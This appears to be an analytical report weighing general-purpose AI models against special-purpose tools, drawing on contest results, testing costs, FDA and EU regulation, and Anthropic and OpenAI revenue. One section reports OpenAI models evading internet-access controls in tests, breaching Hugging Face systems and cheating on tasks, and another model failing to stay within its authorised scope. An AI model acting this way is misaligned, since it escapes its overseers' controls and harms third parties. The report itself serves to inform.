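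OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and it tested o3 on the 2024 problems after the contest. o3 had also received much more reinforcement learning than o1. The comparison therefore supports Sutton's claim about computation, but it doesn't show that o3 did better because it was general. A version of o3 prepared for the contest might have done even better.

OpenAI evidently decided it no longer needed a special version. For the 2025 IOI, it used a group of general models with a simple method for choosing among their answers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reached the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a similar contest for university teams, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems. An experimental OpenAI model solved the remaining problem, according to Willison (2025), and a version of Google's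 Gemini solved 10.

More recent work by Nvidia shows that contest-specific methods still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems using gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Only the procedure for generating, grouping and ranking many candidate programs was specialised.

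The following year their group specialised the model as well. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Nvidia model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on contest problems and ran it during the 2026 IOI under the students' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's fastest chips.

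Ficek and colleagues didn't test a general model on the 2026 problems, so this result doesn't show that their specialised model beat general ones. They did compare single attempts on the 2025 problems, where GLM-5.2, a general model, scored 66.0 per cent and their specialised model scored 59.4 per cent. They had trained the specialised model on worked solutions from GLM-5.2.

For the live contest, the team even chose a less accurate version of the model, compressed to run 3.7 times as fast, although its single-attempt score fell from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent. This made sense because they could generate up to 1,800 programs for each problem, submit 50 and use the judges' scores to improve later attempts. A company that sends each answer straight to a customer can't do this, so it would probably prefer the slower, more accurate version.

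### Small models trained for one job

In 2025, Nvidia researchers argued that small language models should do most of the work inside AI agents. They counted a model as small if it could run on an ordinary personal device, which at the time usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. Much of an agent's work is repetitive, such as putting data into a fixed format or choosing which software tool to use. A small model fine-tuned for one of these steps could do it well enough, and the agent would call a large general model only when needed. The researchers estimated, rather than measured in a trial, that small models could handle between 40 and 70 per cent of the model calls in three open-source agents.

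Ficek and colleagues provide a test in one field. Along with the large Ultra model, which uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters at a time, they trained Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion. The table gives the results of single attempts on three sets of programming problems, in per cent.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
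| Nano after contest training | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra before contest training | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra after contest training | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (general) | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Contest training brought the small model roughly level with a model trained without it that uses 18 times as many parameters at once. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the small model did slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model that wrote its training examples. This is good evidence for the Nvidia argument, because a buyer could get much the same work from a far smaller model. But GLM-5.2 was well ahead of both specialised models on all three sets.

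Specialisation improved Nano by 27 to 54 percentage points but Ultra, the larger model, by only two to five. Part of the difference arose because Nano received more training, including a round of reinforcement learning that the group couldn't afford for Ultra. But a model that already solves most of the problems also has less to learn from practising them. If this holds in other fields, fine-tuning will add less to each new generation of general models, although it may remain an excellent way to improve a cheap one.

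The method also needed 22,000 problems with automatic tests and 1.2 million worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Few companies have comparable data for their own tasks. Ficek and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply outside programming contests. The specialist depended on two general models: Nano as it was before contest training, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose solutions it was trained on.

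### Mathematical olympiads

In mathematics, Google DeepMind also moved from specialised systems to a general one. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the results of two purpose-built systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, which allow a computer to check every step of a proof.

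A year later the company entered a version of its general model, Gemini. It solved five problems for 35 points, a gold-medal result that Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Maginative notes that Gemini worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI also solved five problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

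The two years had different problems, so the seven-point gain isn't an exact measurement. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* mentions that Gemini's training included many solutions to mathematical problems and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Google had thus replaced a specialised architecture with a general model partly adapted to the task.

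Customers couldn't buy that performance at the time. When researchers gave the same problems to general models publicly available in July 2025, none scored more than 13 points. A bronze medal required 19, according to Gizmodo. A buyer needs to know what the product on sale can do, which for a while can be much less than its developer has shown in a contest.

### A market of specialised agents

A different kind of experiment let specialised agents compete with a general one for work. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built an artificial market in which every agent was the same language model with different instructions. An agent's instructions determined when it could act and what it should do. At each step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and received any reward that its action earned:

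*W*(current) ← *W*(current) − *b* + *r*

*W*(previous) ← *W*(previous) + *b*

Here *W* is an agent's wealth, *b* is the current agent's bid and *r* is the reward. An agent could therefore profit by doing preparatory work for others, even if it never finished a task itself. All agents also paid rent. The system removed those that went bankrupt and made slightly altered copies of the richest.

In one test, agents answered financial questions using four tools, including a search of American company filings and a web search. Each ordinary agent had only one tool. Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four to see whether it would take over. The number of copies of this agent rose briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks and then fell back to one, while the agents for filings and web searches grew to between five and eight copies each.

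Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the instructions changed. The filings agent kept making the same few kinds of mistake, such as using the wrong financial year or confusing a division's figures with the whole company's, and revisions to its instructions targeted those mistakes. The general agent had to deal with every kind of mistake, so its instructions filled up with broad advice to check sources, keep definitions consistent and make sure the numbers were plausible. It became more careful but not especially good at any one step.

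This is a sensible account of why narrow roles can help, but all the specialists were general models with narrow instructions. The experiment compares ways of instructing a model, so it can't show whether a model trained for one task would beat a general one. Qi and colleagues name the frozen model as a key limitation. Winning an auction also partly reflected being new, because the system set each newcomer's bid just above those of its current rivals. Staying solvent afterwards is better evidence that an agent was useful.

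The market's overall results were mixed too. On the financial questions it averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for one agent working alone with every tool. On mathematics, its best run scored 57.0 per cent, compared with the single agent's 51.9. But its average was 43.9, so a company that set up such a system once couldn't count on matching the best run.

In another test, the agents had to schedule calculations on a chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. DOSA, a method engineers designed for this problem, scored 80.2, where lower is better. A single general agent scored 43.1, and the market of narrow agents scored 39.3. Most of the improvement came from replacing the purpose-built method with a general model, and dividing the work into narrow roles lowered the score by another 9 per cent. A company using this arrangement would create its specialists by renting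 one general model and giving it several sets of instructions.

### Fields where purpose-built systems lead

Specialised architectures have done best in fields unlike office work. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers built in components for comparing related proteins and handling geometry, and had about 170,000 laboratory-determined structures to train it on. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather forecasting system, on about four decades of records. In 2023 it beat a leading conventional forecast on roughly 90 per cent of the measures tested, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The conventional forecast came from a physical simulation, so this too was a comparison between specialised systems.

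Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting both have plenty of data that isn't text. A general model can learn a lot about contracts from the internet, but very little about how air pressure at thousands of points will change overnight. Predictions in both fields can also be scored clearly, because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and forecasts can be compared with the actual weather. Developers can spend years improving a system against that score without having to judge separately whether its answers are good.

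Self-driving cars add a strict time limit. A car has to detect a child stepping into the road within a fraction of a second, even where it has no phone signal. A model that needs a minute's reasoning in a distant data centre is useless for this, however good its answers are. Chess programs also benefit from speed and a clear score, because they can examine millions of positions a second and every game has a clear result.

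Premise 3 is strongest for tasks with these features. It is much weaker for drafting letters or reviewing contracts, where general models have been trained on a huge amount of relevant text and people disagree about what makes an answer good. Which tasks favour specialised systems may also change as developers train general models on more kinds of data, as they have already done with images and sound.

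Even where a purpose-built system is clearly better, a buyer may want a general one to operate it. A biologist might ask a general agent to find promising proteins in the research literature, run AlphaFold on each and write up the results. General models predict protein structures badly, so the agent would use AlphaFold for that step and do the literature search and write-up itself, since AlphaFold can't do either.

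## Testing, predictability and legal responsibility

A buyer needs to know how often a system fails before relying on it. Premise 4 of the toaster argument is that a special-purpose tool is easier to test, and that its seller can more easily take responsibility for what it does.

A program that accepts a small set of inputs can be tested more thoroughly than one that accepts any text. If a program calculates an insulin dose from five measurements, each with ten possible levels, there are 100,000 combinations, and a computer can check them all overnight. If the program instead reads whatever a patient types, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

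Testers can use a sample instead. The earlier standard of about 300 attempts without a failure is manageable for a tool with one task. A general-purpose system with 1,000 kinds of task would need 300 cases of each kind, or 300,000 in all, and the tasks nobody thought of would go untested. A single sample of all user requests wouldn't solve this, because if one request in 1,000 concerns a drug dose, a system could get every dose wrong and still have an overall error rate of 0.1 per cent.

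A test also needs a standard of success. The philosopher Heather Douglas makes this point in *On Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. She thinks AI has done well at screening tissue for cancer and predicting protein structures partly because success and failure are clear in those tasks, which lets developers train the systems and check them later. Even self-driving cars can be judged by whether they are safer than human drivers. She asks what would count as success for AGI, since nobody has a list of all the mental tasks that people care about, and nobody can define success for some of them, such as ethical judgment. She hopes these doubts about AGI's value will weaken the incentive to build it.

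One reader replies that developers could train a system to increase a company's profit in a simulation, which would require planning and many other abilities, and then do the same for other goals. Profit is a clear standard, but a system could increase it by cheating suppliers, so the company would also need standards for how the system makes money.

Douglas is probably right that AGI has no single standard of success. That makes AGI hard to certify, but companies may still buy it, since they already hire people without a complete test of what they can do. An employer checks a few qualifications, holds an interview and watches the new employee for some months.

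### Testing only the intended use

A buyer can also avoid the problem by testing only the use it intends. An insurer that wants its letters sorted can run a general model on 3,000 of last year's letters and count the mistakes. It would test a special-purpose tool the same way, and the result would be just as informative.

This reply to premise 4 works as long as the insurer keeps using the system it tested, and the system does only what the insurer tested it for. The supplier of a rented model can break the first condition by updating the model. Retesting is cheap for letter sorting because the insurer already has the right answers on file. It costs much more if the model drafts replies, because somebody has to read all the new ones. Reading 3,000 replies at three minutes each takes 150 hours, which costs $6,000 per update at $40 an hour.

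Makers of medical software have worried for some time that a supplier might change its model without notice. In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultant recalls asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024 whether repeating a test every night would be enough to catch such a change. He now advises companies to negotiate a fixed version and advance warning of changes. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) lists other contract risks, including a supplier raising its prices, withdrawing the model, or forbidding its use in health care. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids most of these problems but has to maintain it.

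Special-purpose tools change too. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), 12 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026 were modified versions of devices it had already cleared. But a company that makes its own tool knows when the tool will change and can test the new version first.

### Agents that go beyond their task

The second condition matters most for agents. A program that can only put letters into folders can do no harm beyond sorting them badly. An agent with a web browser and an email account can take many actions that nobody asked for, and a test that counts correctly sorted letters won't detect those actions.

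OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding solutions elsewhere, and that they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Some continued for days after they had the answer. This did not improve their scores, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have missed it.

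The main model was for internal research only, and OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products, so the incident doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do something similar. But it does weaken the assurance that restricting a capable agent's access will keep it within its task. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

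A buyer can reduce the danger by giving an agent fewer tools. An agent that sorts letters needs neither a web browser nor permission to send email. But each restriction rules out some tasks the agent could otherwise do, so a buyer who wants it to be as predictable as a special-purpose tool may have to give up much of its breadth.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

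So far, these events are known to have caused delays but not lost purchases. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training after the Hugging Face incident, but it reports that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products work. Existing customers therefore had little immediate reason to leave, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in giving that account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability. Those questions could affect later purchases.

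Delays can be expensive for the seller even if no customer leaves. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to create and would earn $100 million a month after running costs, until a better model replaces it 12 months after its planned release. If the seller releases the model on time, the seller makes $200 million. If safety problems delay the release by three months, the seller loses $100 million.

### Intended use in medical-device law

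To sell a medical device in the United States, a company must specify what the device is for, and the FDA judges whether it is safe and effective for that use. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. A system meant for any medical task could not meet this requirement because it has no earlier device to match.

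NEXT-Cue, which the FDA cleared on 8 October 2026, is a typical narrow device. It uses brain scans, patient information and cognitive test results to estimate whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia from Alzheimer's disease within five years. According to Inc. Russia, the clearance doesn't cover other medical tasks or diagnosis without a doctor.

The AI devices authorised by the FDA are overwhelmingly special-purpose tools. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko counted 1,614 devices on the agency's public list in September 2026. Of these, 1,230 were in radiology, and 1,553 had been authorised through the 510(k) pathway. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 1,016 authorisations, found that the most common use was taking measurements from medical images.

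It is less clear whether any of them is built on a general model. Mesko reports that none uses generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images or other content. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive the same. One likely exception is UpDoc, a program the FDA cleared in December 2025 to help adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. In June 2026 its maker announced clearance for a product in which patients talk to large language models. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the announcement might refer to a different version.

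If it is the same product, its design explains how it passed review. A doctor sets the glucose targets and dosing rules in advance. The conversational part collects the patient's answers and turns them into structured data, and fixed program logic then calculates the dose. UpDoc has the same stated use as an older insulin calculator that had no conversational part. Like the lawyers' contract reader, it would be a narrow product with a general model inside.

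There may be others. The advisory firm IntuitionLabs mentions a 2026 clearance for an Aidoc product that uses a foundation model to sort urgent cases. The FDA describes its list as incomplete, and in 2025 it was still looking for a way to label devices built on such models.

The list is strong evidence that a narrow purpose helps a device get approved, but much weaker evidence about what hospitals want to buy, because it counts authorisations rather than sales. Radiology may also dominate for reasons other than ease of testing. Pouyan Golshani, who led the study in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), points out that radiologists already had digital images in standard file formats, which gave developers a place to deploy their tools.

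Companies with general models can also avoid the FDA by selling software for uses the law exempts, such as hospital administration. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that many companies were staying with such uses until the FDA clarified its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Hospitals can therefore buy general models that don't appear on the list.

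### Examining software like a doctor

In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA accepted that a generative AI medical device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test with the usual sampling methods (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It suggested adapting the way medicine assesses doctors. A device would first take something like an examination, and then have its abilities confirmed on clinical cases. Its maker would monitor it after it went on sale.

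The standard might be whether the device does a task as well as a typical clinician. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) extends the comparison by noting that medical schools don't test students on every situation they could meet in their careers. This partly answers Douglas, because a regulator doesn't need a complete list of cases if it can compare the system with a person it already trusts to do the job.

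But the proposal still ties the test to a stated use. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or doctors would use it, rather than the general model underneath, and part of the examination would check whether the device stays within its scope. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the proposal doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing.

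The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make general models easier to approve, since their makers can't test everything beforehand. Lenz has found the FDA reluctant to make this trade in practice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it doesn't propose any policy. Formal rules may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued its main guidance years later.

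### Models and uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and high-risk uses separately. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and provide information to the companies that build on them. The high-risk rules apply to uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, whether the system is general or narrow. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules.

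| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

The EU's AI Office has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A company that sells a general model in Europe therefore already has duties as its developer, but most of the duties for high-risk uses have not yet taken effect.

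The high-risk rules depend heavily on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as intended if the provider presents a general system as suitable for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages it. The guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't be binding, but they suggest that advertising a system for broad use could bring extra duties.

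A provider that excludes high-risk uses can pass the responsibility to someone else. Suppose a general assistant's maker clearly rules out hiring decisions, and a recruitment firm turns the assistant into a product that ranks applicants. The recruitment firm then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that go with it.

This supports the part of premise 4 about responsibility. An employer gets a product with one stated purpose from a seller who must answer for it, a responsibility the maker of the general assistant didn't want. But the recruitment firm still paid to use a general system, so the law can favour narrow products without removing the demand for general models. The firm is also answerable for a component that another company built and can change.

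### Whether people will always check the work

A buyer who can't fully test a system can have a person check what it produces. Some people think companies will always insist on this. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement who doubted that AGI posed a serious threat to human survival or thought the movement gave it too much attention. One found it hard to imagine a commercial use in which people told an AGI to solve a problem and "then we wouldn't judge the solution". Another expected that someone would always try to understand a solution before carrying it out.

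These predictions come from people Trötzmüller chose for their scepticism, and only a quarter of them worked with AI as more than a small part of their jobs. "Always" was already too strong in 2022, because banks' fraud detectors work too fast for a person to check each score first.

General models now also do some customer-facing work without a person approving each reply first. The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* sends only unresolved conversations to human staff. MedTech Dive reports that an FDA pilot programme includes an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. In UpDoc, the doctor's control comes mainly from dosing rules set before the conversation, rather than from approving each reply. Companies may still supervise such systems closely by setting limits, reviewing samples and taking over difficult cases.

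The law sometimes gives sellers a reason to keep a person involved. In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from medical device regulation if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In Europe, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, high-risk systems must have human oversight. Involving a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

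Elsewhere, whether to check answers depends mostly on cost. Suppose each mistake costs a company $100, and a person can check an answer for $1 and catch every mistake. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 1 per cent of answers are wrong. A special-purpose tool with a proven error rate of 0.5 per cent costs the company an average of 50 cents per answer in mistakes, so the company can leave its answers unchecked. If the company doesn't know a general system's error rate, it may have to check every answer, at $1 each. The tool's known record then saves 50 cents per answer, which is 50 times the general system's one-cent running cost in the earlier cost model. An insurer covering the company's losses would presumably also charge less for a system with a known record.

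Checking gradually removes this advantage. If the first 300 answers contain no mistakes, the company can be 95 per cent confident that further checking costs more than it saves. Checking those answers costs $300, and a retailer with 10,000 queries a day could do it in a morning. A manufacturer with 300 supplier contracts a year would need a year, and would have to start again if the AI vendor updated the model in the meantime.

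## What customers have paid for

General-purpose models already have many buyers, contrary to step 5 of the toaster argument, which concludes that such systems will find few. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI reportedly had about $10 billion. A narrower version of step 5 could still be true if customers use a general model for only one kind of work, buy it inside a special-purpose product, or pay less than it costs to supply.

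### Revenue and users

Anthropic's figures are firmer than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added the third quarter in an amendment a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the amendment, reports quarterly revenue of $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. These quarterly accounts are unaudited.

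OpenAI is still a private company. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), attributes the $10 billion to an unnamed person familiar with figures that OpenAI gave investors on 10 November. OpenAI declined to comment. The newest figure is annualized revenue of about $50 billion through November, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which also reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal projections.

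| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (31 October) | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| Basis | Company filings | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |

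Annualised revenue projects a recent sales pace over a full year, so it can mislead when sales change quickly. It also depends on accounting. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI figure of about $70 billion came down to $50 billion partly because of accounting. The two companies have historically counted revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer might record $100 of revenue and another $80.

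OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Nobody knows how many of the non-paying users would pay if the free version disappeared.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, as charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. For firms with at least 250 employees, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7 per cent in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Earlier Census figures aren't comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services.

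*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share than the Census does. In its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent of the firms used AI. The Census figure covers use in the previous two weeks and includes a huge number of very small firms, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither survey separates general models from special-purpose tools, and both count a firm as a user however much it spends.

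Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from relatively few customers, but they spend enough to support a very large business. Sacra, a market-research firm, reports that 11,900 large customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent, of the company's revenue over 12 months, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, at roughly $230 each, about the price of a personal subscription for a year.

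### What people use general models for

The largest usage study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. They used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work.

Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29 per cent of messages. Seeking information and writing each made up about 24 per cent. Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40 per cent of work messages. In two-thirds of all writing messages, people asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Only 4.2 per cent of messages concerned computer programming.

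No single narrow tool would have served these users, but a tutor, an editor and a search engine together might have covered most of what they did. The study therefore doesn't rule out a market of several special-purpose products. It also measures use, mostly by people who didn't pay.

Claude's customers do much more programming. The January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index* analysed conversations from November 2025, using Claude to match each one to a task in the O*NET occupational database. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations on Claude's own website and nearly half of the traffic through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

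The same report also found a long tail. The ten most common tasks made up only 24 per cent of conversations on the website, although people used Claude for more than 3,000 different tasks. A company that built ten excellent tools for those ten tasks would have left three-quarters of the conversations to somebody else. (Anthropic, like OpenAI, was studying its own customers, and its report counts conversations rather than revenue.)

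Small businesses seem to be using AI for more of their work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's small-business programme. Among those using AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2026, while the share using it to write marketing material fell from 74 to 65 per cent. People who join such a programme may be unusually keen to try new methods, and the survey doesn't show whether they used one general product or several narrow ones.

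### Why both sides can claim coding

Anthropic reports revenue by how customers pay, not what they use its models for, so its accounts don't show how much comes from coding. Indirect evidence suggests a lot does. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) attributes the company's growth particularly to Claude Code, an agent that plans, writes and tests software. In June 2026, PitchBook (2026), an investor-data firm, put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and rising. That figure excludes whatever Anthropic earned from other companies' coding products that run on its models.

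华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports that customers paid Anthropic $13.06 billion for usage in the first half of 2026, about four times the $3.22 billion they paid for subscriptions. Coding agents run up large bills under usage-based pricing because rereading files, running tests and trying again can take a great many tokens.

In the third quarter, business users of Claude Enterprise who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 per cent of users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. This exaggerates the usual gap because it compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average user without it. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) gives a more typical figure for large companies. Over 220 working days, $13 a day comes to about $2,900, a small fraction of what most American programmers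 earn.

People who favour special-purpose tools can reasonably cite these sales as evidence. Programmers bought help with programming, and office workers who wanted help with other things spent little. Anthropic also specialised to some extent. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a Reuters explainer, credits the company's rise partly to an early decision to focus its training on coding.

But the product that programmers bought runs on the same general model that drafts letters and summarises contracts. Programming is more varied than a task like making toast, because each program does something different and the programmer describes it in ordinary language. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, relays an example of NASA engineers using Claude Code to plan navigation commands for a rover on Mars.

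Coding sales are good evidence that one large, well-paid occupation will buy from general-model developers, but weak evidence about what accountants or nurses will buy. They also can't show whether programmers value Claude's other abilities, because few programmers have had the option of an equally good, cheaper model that only writes code. If many switched to such a model when it appeared, this revenue would support the case for special-purpose tools much better than it does now.

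### Who supplies the model and who gets paid

Many buyers never deal with the company whose model they use. They buy from an application company, which pays the model's developer. The developer pays cloud companies for computing, and the cloud companies buy chips, often from Nvidia.

Programmers pay for Cursor, a well-known code editor with AI built in. When a programmer asks for a change, Cursor finds the relevant files and sends them to a model with the request. The model may come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, in which case Cursor pays that developer for the tokens. Cursor then shows the proposed change in the editor, where the programmer can accept or reject it.

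Since October 2025 Cursor has also offered its own coding model, Composer. Cursor made the second version by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, further for programming. Composer is therefore close to the cheaper code-only alternative that would test what programmers want, although its developers still found it worthwhile to start with a general model.

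Harvey sells a similar product to law firms, which pay for software that searches their documents, reviews contracts and drafts legal text. Harvey first built the software on OpenAI's models, and in 2024 the two companies trained a special version on American case law. OpenAI supplied the general model, and Harvey supplied the legal expertise and the finished product.

The special training didn't give Harvey a lasting lead. In May 2025 it announced that it would also use models from Anthropic and Google. It reported that seven models, three of them not from OpenAI, now did better on its own legal benchmark than the Harvey system it had originally tested. In the programming contests, too, the next general model overtook a specially prepared one. Harvey still reached $100 million in annualised revenue that August, so lawyers evidently valued the rest of the product, including its connections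 to legal databases and the controls that keep each client's documents private.

### How the revenue divides

Some investors in application companies expect specialised products to keep most of the value. The best breakdown of spending comes from Menlo Ventures, which has a financial interest in the opposite outcome as an investor in Anthropic. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year.

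| What companies bought | Estimated spending, 2025 |
|---|---|
| General assistants and other products for any department | $8.4 billion |
| Products for one department, including $4.0 billion for coding | $7.3 billion |
| Products for one industry, such as health care or law | $3.5 billion |
| Access to models, computing for training and other infrastructure | About $18 billion |

Customers spent $10.8 billion on products for one department or industry, or 29 per cent of the total. That is a substantial market, and it would be larger if it included general assistants that companies bought for a single purpose. But it is well under half of the spending, even before subtracting what the application companies paid for the models they used.

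Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) cites a VentureBeat report that Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together provided about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue in 2025. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that year. The combined share is 24 per cent in both cases, so Cursor and Copilot may well be the two customers, but Anthropic hasn't named them.

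Revenue can make an application company look more successful than it is. Suppose a programmer pays $40 a month for a coding product, and the seller passes $30 of that to a model developer. The seller has $40 in revenue but only $10 for its staff and everything else. Anthropic spent 55 per cent of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the model developer spends the same share, $16.50 goes to suppliers of chips, data centres and electricity, and the developer keeps $13.50. The computing suppliers then receive more than either the seller of the specialised product or the developer of the general model keeps.

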